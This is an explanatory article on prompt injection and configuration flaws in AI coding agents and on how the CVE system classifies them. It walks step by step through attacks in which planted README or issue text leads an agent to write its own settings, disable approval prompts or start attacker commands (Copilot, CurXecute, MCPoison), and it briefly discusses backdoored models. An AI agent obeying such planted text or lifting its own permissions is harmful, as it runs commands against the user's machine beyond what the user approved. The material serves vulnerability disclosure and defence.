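# Security flaws in AI coding agents and the CVE system

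## Coding agents, prompt injection and the CVE system

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase and acts on it through tools such as a file editor and a shell (a command line that can run any program on the machine). Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are well-known examples. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), such tools completed lines of code between 2020 and 2022, began to answer questions in a chat window as well in 2022, and have edited files and run commands on their own since 2024.

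A developer can read and discard a bad suggestion in a chat window, but a coding agent may act before anyone has read anything, using the developer's own access to files, passwords and networks. Much of what the agent reads comes from strangers, such as public code, documentation, bug reports and web pages. Since 2023, and much more often since 2025, researchers have shown that text planted in these sources can make an agent act on the developer's machine. Vendors have treated many of these findings as ordinary software bugs. They released a patch, and the flaw received an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability one identifier.

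### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the ordinary code around the model, which builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes out, with the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes nearly the same one:

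1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. In Codex this includes the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force, standing instructions from several sources, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call. Bolin's sample request is to add a diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a project to newcomers, and the model's tool call is a command that prints the README.
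3. The harness checks whether the permissions allow the call.
4. The tool runs.
5. The harness appends the output to the context, here the text of the README, and sends the whole of it back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix some failing tests takes three passes with tool calls (run the tests, read two files, edit one and run the tests again) and a fourth for the closing message. Larger tasks take dozens of calls. Earlier text stays in the context, so a sentence from a file that the agent opened at the start is still there many steps later, unless the harness has shortened the conversation because it grew too long.

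The permission check in step 3 can take several forms. The user or the vendor can write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for particular calls. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. When a call needs approval, the harness shows an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses it. Developers can also attach hooks, which are their own code that runs at fixed points in the loop and can block a call before it happens. If a call is refused, the session continues. The harness returns a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't continue.

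Some of these approvals come from a model rather than a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions, including many that used to prompt the user for approval. The explicit rules are still code.

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a running command can reach, regardless of who approved the command. It often does not cover everything an agent does. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, and that tools from other sources must enforce their own guardrails.

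Agents mostly get those other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent read-only data, reusable instructions and functions to call, for instance to search a company's chat history or query a database. A local MCP server runs on the developer's machine, and the harness starts it with a command from a configuration file. Anyone who can change that file can therefore choose a command for the harness to run.

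### Why text can act as an instruction

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to coding tools. The attacker in this paper can alter only outside material that the developer later brings into a project, not the developer's machine, and succeeds if the agent runs an unauthorised command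 while doing the developer's task.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly written site passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database cannot run anything in the data. David C warns that the comparison is misleading, because a language model has no such separation. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning the next fragment of text to predict from everything before it.

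Vendors label text by its source. Bolin lists four roles that OpenAI's interface attaches to the items in a Codex prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. But these labels enter the same stream as the text they describe, and their effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary, meaning one that can be relied on to hold. The labels can also mislead the model about who wrote the text. Claude Code loads a project's own instruction file as a user message at the start of each session, so a line that a stranger wrote into that file is labelled as the user's.

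Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models internally represent the role of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to tell which tag surrounded the text. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose internals anyone can download). The classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. On three models, text written like a user's request but placed inside the tag for tool output still had a 79% to 88% probability of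 being user text. In these tests, writing style had more influence than the tags, and an attacker can control the style of injected text. The method needs a model's internal states, so outsiders cannot run it on the closed models that many commercial coding agents use.

A more general argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's smallest possible error rate is

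½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. The error reaches zero only without overlap. For the model's first layer, overlap is certain, because a word like "should" has the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the text's surroundings have already shaped each representation, Pant and colleagues assume overlap rather than prove it. The result also concerns perfect prevention and puts no number on how often an attack will work; measured success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's effort.

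Still, their theorem does not cover a system in which some mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls may run. In a coding agent, the harness can be that mechanism. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) traces the problem to the division between harness and model. The harness holds the user's privileges, while the model picks the names of the files and other resources on which those privileges act. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider can steer it into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C expects that models will remain confusable, so he recommends putting the effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

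### The life of a CVE

A safeguard in code can have a bug, and the software industry has a settled routine for bugs that affect security. The finder usually starts by reporting the bug privately to the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then keeps quiet for an embargo period while the vendor prepares a fix, and publishes once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, neither sets the deadline nor requires an embargo. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) only list an embargo among the common elements of a disclosure policy, so the finder and vendor decide how long to wait.

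During this period, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign identifiers within a stated scope, gives the flaw its identifier, such as CVE-2025 followed by a serial number. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and the CNA with the closest scope gets the first chance to assign. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program must judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability, roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to cause harm. If it is, that body directs another CNA to assign an identifier. If the vendor is not a CNA, the vendor or, failing that, the finder can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that serves as a CNA of last resort. Under the rules, CNAs assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

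A CVE identifier is only reserved until its record is published. A CNA that discloses the identifier should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must include at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should list the versions that contain the fix. A CNA can later withdraw a record, which moves it to the "rejected" state, or leave it published with a "disputed" tag. That tag may be temporary or stay indefinitely, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE program's podcast, We Speak CVE.

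A severity score usually accompanies the record. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how far the attacker can then read, alter or disable the victim's data. The score is separate from the identifier. MITRE's instructions for requesting an identifier describe CVSS information as "helpful", whereas a request that omits the product, version or description may be delayed.

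At the end of the chain, the organisation that uses the software runs a vulnerability scanner. The scanner compares the installed version of each program with the versions listed as affected in published records, and raises an alert on a match. The shared CVE identifier makes this possible. CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* notes that before CVE existed, two tools could report the same bug under two names and count it twice. Scanning this way assumes that the product has numbered versions, some with the flaw and some without.

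### From a planted line to a command

Consider an invented agent and an invented project. Somebody has added a line to the project's README, worded like one more setup step.

1. A developer downloads the project and asks the agent to get it running. The model proposes to read the README, and the harness allows it, since reading project files is what the agent is for.
2. The README's text enters the context with the planted line in it.
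3. The model follows the line and proposes a file write: a new entry in a configuration file that lists helper programs for the harness to start.
4. The harness checks the write. Its rule lets the agent edit anything in the project folder without an approval prompt, and the configuration file happens to lie in that folder.
5. The harness loads the changed file and starts the program in the new entry. The attacker's command now runs with the developer's privileges.

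Only the model could have refused the hostile request between steps 2 and 3. README files are full of legitimate requests to install and configure software, and ordinary code cannot reliably identify a hostile one. Filtering for suspicious phrases would not work either because, as David C observes, an attacker can keep rewording a request.

Steps 4 and 5 are different because the harness could have checked them in ways that don't depend on the README's wording or the model's response to it. It could have refused to write to its own configuration file, or shown an approval prompt with the file's name and the proposed change. It could have asked again before starting a program that nobody had approved, or run the program in a sandbox. An engineer can write and test such a fix and ship it under a new version number, and the rest of the CVE routine follows. Approval prompts are the weakest of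 these checks because they only work if the user reads them. Liu and colleagues switched on automatic execution for their tests on the grounds that developers often work that way.

Code could also restrict the agent earlier. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would remove the agent's permission to edit files as soon as it opened a stranger's README. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent most of the work the developer wanted done.

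A planted line could instead ask for something smaller, such as a slightly weaker password check in the source file that the developer told the agent to edit. The permission check would allow this call because it writes to a permitted file and runs no command. Only the model, or a person who reads the change afterwards, could reject it. A fix would have to change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it produces. Retraining can make the model less likely to follow a planted line, but no test can cover every way to word one. For the flaw at step 4, the vendor can close the reported route and name the version that does so, and a researcher with a set publication date can press for that. This raises the question of whether disclosure pressure works better when the fix lies in the harness than when it lies in the weights.

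## What counts as a vulnerability, and who decides

A researcher can use a CVE identifier to put pressure on a vendor only after someone has judged the flaw to be a vulnerability. The CVE Program's glossary and its rules for CNAs set the criteria, and a CNA applies them. For a coding agent, the CNA is often the company that makes it. The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

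### The definition and the rules that refine it

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read what should be secret, change what should stay as it is, or stop something from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy is an unwritten one that users reasonably rely on. If an agent shows an approval prompt before every shell command, a command that runs without one violates such a policy. A vendor with a written policy names the security boundaries it undertakes to defend, and crossing one counts as a vulnerability.

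Most of the rules for applying this definition use "should" or "may", so a CNA can decide differently. Under Rule 4.1.1, if a vendor concludes that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. No rule gives the same weight to a vendor's conclusion that it has none.

Rule 4.1.3 covers default settings, and version 4.2.0 added substantial guidance to it. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if its effect on security would surprise users or is barely documented. They may decide otherwise when the vendor has documented the default consistently and users widely know about it. If an authorised user changes a well-documented setting, the result should not count as a vulnerability. Suppose two agents edit files without asking, one by default and the other because its user switched off the approval prompts. The same planted text would do the same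 damage in both, but only the first is likely to get a CVE.

Under Rule 4.1.6, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, one that nobody expects to work every time, should not count as a vulnerability. For example, a virus scanner does not have a vulnerability just because it misses a new virus. The exceptions are techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific flaws in implementation, such as a scanner skipping every file with a space in its name. Coding agents rely on both imperfect and strict defences. Training a model to ignore planted instructions is inherently imperfect, and so is using a classifier model to review tool calls. A harness rule that forbids writes outside the project folder should work every time, so a way around it counts as a vulnerability.

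Under Rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. Under Rule 4.2.11, CNAs should give separate identifiers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently of each other. If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier under Rule 4.4.3 so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

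### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

These rules leave open whether a model can itself be the vulnerable product. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on the chipmaker's technical blog, contains a detailed argument that it almost never is. The argument has four steps:

1. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
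2. A model's weights are a static file of numbers. Exploitable flaws lie in the code around them, meaning the framework that loads the weights and the application that uses them.
3. When an attacker copies a model by querying it, recovers its training data or jailbreaks it, the model is performing inference as designed. The fault is in an application that failed to control access or catch malicious queries.
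4. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can mount these attacks. An identifier for one model would only restate that models are susceptible, and users could do nothing with it.

NVIDIA concludes that the CVE identifier belongs to the application or framework. It treats tampered weights and poisoned training data mostly as a matter for supply-chain security, which involves checking where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. For each case, NVIDIA asks whether the model has stopped doing the inference it was built for in a way that breaches a security property, and whether the issue is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It writes that both answers are no in almost all cases. It allows one exception, for weights that an attacker poisoned during training.

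NVIDIA's definition is narrower than the glossary's because it omits the clause about security policies. The omission weakens the claim that a model performing inference as designed cannot be at fault. Software with an insecure default also works as designed, and CNAs should still treat the default as a vulnerability. Whether a behaviour is designed matters less than whether it lets an attacker violate a policy that users could rely on. For most models, such a policy is hard to find. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests or ignore planted instructions without promising that it always will.

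NVIDIA's point that models are static files is weak, because a software library also does nothing until a program loads it, and one of the CVE Program's own examples is a vulnerability in a library. Rule 4.2.3 also bars a CNA from rejecting a report merely because the product is a model. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for attacks that happen while a model is loading. Some model file formats can contain code, and a framework that reads such a file may run it. Converting the model to a safe format removes the risk, so the flaw is in the format or the framework, and any CVE should be assigned to one of those.

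NVIDIA compares these attacks to blind SQL injection to show that the application is at fault. In blind SQL injection, an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through an application that exposes raw queries, while the database works as designed. David C's objection to the SQL comparison applies here too, since parameterised queries would fix that application but have no equivalent for a model's input. NVIDIA faults applications that do not "detect or bound adversarial queries". For a coding agent, bounding them is far easier than detecting them, though it would not catch a planted request for a weaker password check.

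NVIDIA's second question has no counterpart in the CVE rules, which do not require a flaw to be unique to one product. If two unrelated programs contain the same mistake in code they do not share, each should get its own identifier. The rules don't require a flaw to be fixable either, since the independently fixable test only determines how many identifiers to assign. NVIDIA's practical point, that a record is useful because it separates affected versions from unaffected ones, is stronger. If a record listed every version of a model because the model sometimes follows planted text, scanners would raise an alert wherever that model was installed, and there would be no fixed version to install. Models differ in how often planted text succeeds, but a record marks a version as affected, unaffected or unknown, and a scanner cannot do much with a success rate.

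NVIDIA also worries that identifiers for models would add noise. Rule 4.4.3 allows some noise so that people have a shared name for a doubtful issue. So in a close case, a CNA that follows the rules should assign an identifier where NVIDIA would not.

### A jailbreak, a README and a backdoored model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If the only result is text, the attacker has gained no access and changed nobody's data, so the jailbreak has no security impact and should not count as a vulnerability under rule 4.1.2. Rule 4.1.6 may also exclude jailbreaks by analogy, because refusal training looks like an inherently imperfect defence, though the rule refers to "detection or exploit mitigation techniques" and not to training. A critic could argue that refusal training is fundamentally ineffective and so falls under the rule's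 exception. NVIDIA also argues that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, because the model applied its parameters as trained.

Prompt injection can count as a vulnerability when it affects more than the model's text output. CVE-2024-5184 covers an email-analysis product, not the language model inside it. A malicious user could inject a prompt to take over the service's logic and make it leak its built-in instructions and other sensitive data.

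In the invented README example, the attacker went from no access to running commands as the developer, which is a clear security impact. By default, the harness allowed the write to its configuration file without an approval prompt, so rule 4.1.3 applies too. NVIDIA's test would place the flaw in the application, which agrees with the CVE rules in this case. The model's tendency to follow the line doesn't need an identifier, because the vendor can block the attack without changing the model.

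The right number of identifiers for the README flaw is less obvious. The harness allowed a write to its own configuration file and started a program that nobody had approved. Each mistake is dangerous alone. A downloaded project might arrive with the hostile entry already in its configuration file, so the attacker needs no write. An agent that can rewrite its own settings might switch off the approval prompts without ever starting a new program. The vendor can fix either mistake without fixing the other, which suggests two identifiers. But a CNA might see a single chain of events, and a CNA that is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign only one.

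The CNA may still decline to assign a CVE ID if the vendor had documented the default well and users widely knew of it, and it should decline if the user had turned the prompts off. Liu and colleagues ran their attacks on coding tools with automatic execution switched on. If a vendor ships its product with that setting off, it could cite the rule on user-made changes against a report that relied on automatic execution, however common the setting is among developers.

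A backdoored weight file contains a hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into it. NVIDIA gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing a secret trigger. A coding model could have a similar trigger that makes it write insecure code. Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code, such as ordinary malware, as a vulnerability. But under rule 4.1.8, they may treat products modified to become malicious, including trojan horses and backdoors, as vulnerabilities. A tampered copy of a well-known model fits that description, while a model whose author built it to deceive from the start looks more like malware.

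Here NVIDIA can answer yes to both its questions. The model no longer does what its users want, and the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact" that an identifier can single out. Users can also delete the file and install a clean copy, so nobody has to repair the weights. If the attacker poisoned the data before the original training run, though, there may be no clean copy, and the developer would have to retrain. NVIDIA is cautious even about this exception and thinks checks on a file's origin and integrity are often the better tool.

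### The weakness class for prompt injection

Each record must include the type or cause of the flaw, which CNAs should take from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Since November 2024 the list has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted that June. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a copy of the entry, titled *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. CWE-1427 covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives. The weakness therefore belongs to the product that builds the prompt, which is also NVIDIA's view. The entry is listed under CWE-77, the class for command injection.

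CNAs have already used the class for application flaws. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue on GitLab, a code-hosting platform. The record gives three ranges of affected versions, each ending at a numbered release. The examples in the CWE-1427 entry include CVE-2024-5565, a flaw in a library that turns questions into database queries. Prompt injection let an attacker run arbitrary Python code instead of the intended chart-drawing code.

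CWE-1427 fits coding agents less well. According to its notes, a different CWE might be needed where a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". CWE-1426 may describe the README example better. Cisco says this class highlights the danger of failing to validate an AI system's output, and the harness in the example acted on the model's proposed write without an adequate check. Since a CNA could reasonably choose either class, or a traditional one, anyone who searches the catalogue for CWE-1427 alone will miss some flaws in coding agents.

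The entry also rates sanitising user-controllable input as highly effective, which is more optimistic than David C's view that attackers can keep rewording a request. In one of its examples, a small program puts two weakness numbers from the user into a prompt, and the fix is to check that each input consists of "CWE-" followed by digits. A README has no fixed format to check against, which explains part of the difference. The entry lists training the model to disregard malicious inputs as another remedy, but gives it no effectiveness rating and advises repeating each test several times, and again whenever the weights change.

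### Vendors as judges of their own products

If the vendor of a commercial coding agent is a CNA, it usually has the first chance to assign an identifier, which the rules call a right of first refusal. When a vendor declines to assign one for a flaw that is already public, a higher body called a Root reviews the decision. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign an identifier. The Root must also step in when the vendor has announced in advance that it will not assign identifiers for such flaws.

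A researcher who keeps a flaw private under an embargo has fewer options when the vendor refuses an identifier than one who has already published. If the vendor concludes that no vulnerability exists, the researcher must use the program's dispute process, for which the rules set no 72-hour limit. If the vendor agrees that there is a vulnerability but declines to assign an identifier, no dispute is necessary. A requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign the identifier, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

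Version 4.2.0 removed one obstacle for researchers. A CNA must now offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict the steps needed for assignment and publication. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right of first refusal. This could matter when a vendor accepts reports only through a bug bounty program with secrecy conditions.

Overruling a vendor can also take time. MITRE describes such disputes as common with CNAs that operate a "bug bar", a threshold of risk below which they assign no identifiers. When MITRE takes over these cases as the CNA of last resort, it treats them as ordinary requests and ranks them among all the others waiting. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that oversees the program, said that AI-generated reports were lengthening these queues. He added that overloaded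 vendors may struggle to validate findings in time.

OpenAI, which makes Codex, issued a policy on 20 November 2025 for assigning CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers technical flaws discovered by people outside the company's standard internal security process. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", meaning behaviour or content such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs those reports to other channels. The exclusion of jailbreaks agrees with the result above. The list of exclusions does not include indirect prompt injection. If a README made Codex run a hostile command, it would harm the user's machine through software that OpenAI distributes, so the flaw should qualify for an identifier. But the list ends in "etc", and OpenAI makes the first decision on what else it covers.

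Other parts of the policy are harder to reconcile with the CVE rules. OpenAI assigns identifiers only for exploitable flaws that are also "important security issues". Under the rules, a CNA should assign one, regardless of the flaw's importance, whenever it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the flaw to become public. Because this is a "should", OpenAI's stricter test does not break the rules, but a researcher who reports a minor flaw has grounds to dispute a refusal. OpenAI also assigns no identifiers for misconfigurations. This is consistent with the rules if the user made the mistake, but much less so if the mistake is an insecure default. Nor does it assign them for defence-in-depth fixes, which add protection behind an existing layer. A vendor that regards the approval prompt as the real defence could put a missing harness check in this category.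 OpenAI generally assigns no identifiers for flaws on its own servers, presumably because users have nothing to install.

Evidence about Anthropic's role is thinner. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the company became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. That scope would include Claude Code. The article is a secondary source, and the CVE Program's own partner list is the authority on a CNA's scope. The article also links the designation to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in other people's software, but the reported scope does not support that link because it covers only Anthropic's own products and projects.

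In August, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the CVE program had separately given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status for vulnerabilities their models discover in certain software made by others. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* limits the trial to an initial six months. A participating lab must not assign an identifier for a product whose vendor is itself a CNA. If Anthropic is the CNA for Claude Code, OpenAI cannot use the pilot to assign identifiers to flaws in that product, and Anthropic cannot use it for flaws in Codex. For other vendors' products, a lab can assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The pilot also has a lower bar than OpenAI's policy for its own products, because any public disclosure that meets the CVE criteria should get an identifier "regardless of severity level".

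### Draft guidance and a first count

The CVE Program has been trying since 2024 to write guidance for CNAs that face these questions. Its AI Working Group grew out of a couple of extra meetings, and in August 2024 the CVE Board (2024), which manages the rules, called for a charter so that it could vote on the group officially. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the program's stance (CVE Board, 2025). It also surveyed its members on which specific cases should get a CVE, with "surprisingly mixed results", according to the Board's notes from 22 January. The members were still working out how to distinguish terms such as "model" and "system".

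On 1 October 2025 the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. It covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, a view close to NVIDIA's. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. Version 4.2.0 of the rules followed nearly eleven months later. Its revision history lists no new rule specific to AI, although the changes on insecure defaults and imperfect defences both affect coding agents.

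Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how many AI flaws the catalogue holds. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it, and ran it on about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system sorted them into three groups: unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", meaning threats aimed at AI systems as such. It then matched the adversarial group against a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the American standards institute. It classed roughly 2,000 records, about 1.57%, as relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records and adversarial ones 0.52%, or about 670. The recent growth in the adversarial group began in 2024.

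The split fits the working group's view that most AI-related CVEs describe ordinary software problems, but the exact figures are less certain. If the system had wrongly flagged one in 200 of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group. The groups are also based on what a flaw concerns, not where it was fixed, so a record in the adversarial group may still describe a bug that the vendor fixed in application code. The count also leaves out reports that a CNA rejected before assigning an identifier.

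## Agents that rewrite settings or run untrusted project files

In the invented README example, the harness let the agent write to a configuration file without asking the user, and later started a program named in that file. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the CVE catalogue gained records for real flaws of this kind in GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. In most of them, the product treated a file in the project folder as ordinary text when it was written or downloaded, then as configuration the next time the product read it.

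Vendors put settings in the project folder so that teams can share them. *Caught in the Hook*, a report by the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), explains that developers who download a project with a Claude Code settings file automatically get the same settings as their teammates. But the settings then sit next to the source code, where the agent must be able to write and every contributor can make changes. An attacker can plant text that leads the agent to write hostile settings, or put hostile settings in the project and wait for a developer to open it. The second attack doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

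### Agents that change their own permissions

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the open project folder without approval, and it saved the changes directly to disk. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, connects this behaviour to an option in the project's VS Code settings file that turns off all of Copilot's approval prompts. The agent could remove its own restrictions by editing that file. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry in a cloud security company's database, an attacker could plant instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. Once the model had followed them and changed the setting, Copilot could run the attacker's commands without asking.

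The harness treated writes inside the project folder as safe. That assumption roughly holds for source code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but not for a file that controls whether later actions need approval, because one write there disables every check after it.

Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August 2025, with a CVSS score of 7.8. Microsoft's data, which STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces, list an official fix and no known exploitation. Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that lets an attacker run code locally. The description doesn't mention an agent, a settings file or an approval prompt, or explain what the fix changed. Still, an approval prompt before any write to that settings file would stop the attack, however the planted text was worded.

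Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, already had a partial safeguard of this sort. Its agent needed approval to edit a dotfile, a file whose name begins with a full stop and which usually holds settings, but not to create one. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-54135, if a project had no MCP configuration file, planted text could lead the agent to create one with a hostile entry, and Cursor would run the attacker's command without the user's approval.

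Aim Labs researchers found this flaw and named it CurXecute. The planted text could arrive through an MCP server that fetches data from an outside service, and CyberScoop gives Slack and GitHub as examples. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, describes what an attacker could do "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". The advisory thus treats the missing approval, rather than the injection, as the problem Cursor had to fix.

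The CVE record lists every version of Cursor below 1.3.9 as affected, but *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025), Aim Labs' own post, gives 1.3 as the fixed version. In a passage quoted by SC Media, Aim Labs explains that the agent's suggested edits were written to disk before the user responded, so the command ran even if the user rejected the edit. The CVE record mentions only the creation of new files. Cursor may have fixed two related mistakes in two releases, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum version.

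Cursor fixed a near-identical flaw, CVE-2025-54130, in the same version. The only difference was that the agent could create a settings file for the editor instead of one for MCP. That file could make the editor run an attacker's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, classes the flaw as improper authorisation. The CurXecute record instead lists operating-system command injection and the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source. A search for prompt injection's own class, CWE-1427, would find neither flaw.

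The severity scores are not much more consistent. Microsoft rated its Copilot flaw as a local attack that needs some user action, while CurXecute is scored 8.6 in its CVE record as a network attack that needs none. In both cases a developer asks an agent for help and the agent reads a stranger's text, so the scores differ largely because the CNAs described the same situation differently.

To fix both Cursor flaws, the harness only had to treat the creation of a sensitive file like an edit to one, and the model could still propose the write. But such a check has to recognise every sensitive file. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) traces one failure, which Cursor fixed in version 1.7, to a case-sensitive check on case-insensitive file systems.

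### Approval that outlasts a change

Cursor also had a flaw in how it handled approvals. When it found a new MCP entry in a project, it asked the user for approval. In *CVE-2025-54136*, another Check Point report, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor stored the approval under the entry's name and did not check later whether the command behind that name had changed.

An attacker with write access to a shared project could exploit this in three stages:

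1. The attacker adds an MCP entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker replaces the command and leaves the name alone. Cursor runs the new command without a prompt the next time the colleague updates or reopens the project, and again every time after that.

Check Point called the flaw MCPoison. It requires no prompt injection and doesn't involve the language model. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) scores it 7.2, lower than CurXecute. One reason is that the attacker must first have considerable access, either permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's machine. A disgruntled colleague, or anyone who had stolen a colleague's account, would have the first kind.

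Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with the fix on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the fix, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an MCP entry, even one added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. The harness can do this with a simple comparison of the stored text and the current text.

However, an exact comparison now prompts users about trivial changes, and people who see many prompts tend to read them less carefully. It also checks only the text of the entry. If an approved entry starts a program that downloads its latest version each time, or connects to a server that somebody else runs, the behaviour can change while the entry stays identical. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". Ari Marzouk, whose study of AI code editors appears below, advises users to keep monitoring the MCP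 servers they have approved, because an attacker can breach a trusted one.

### Project files that run before the user agrees

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, it shows a trust dialog asking whether they trust the files there. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three ways a project's own settings could take effect without proper consent, the first on 21 July 2025.

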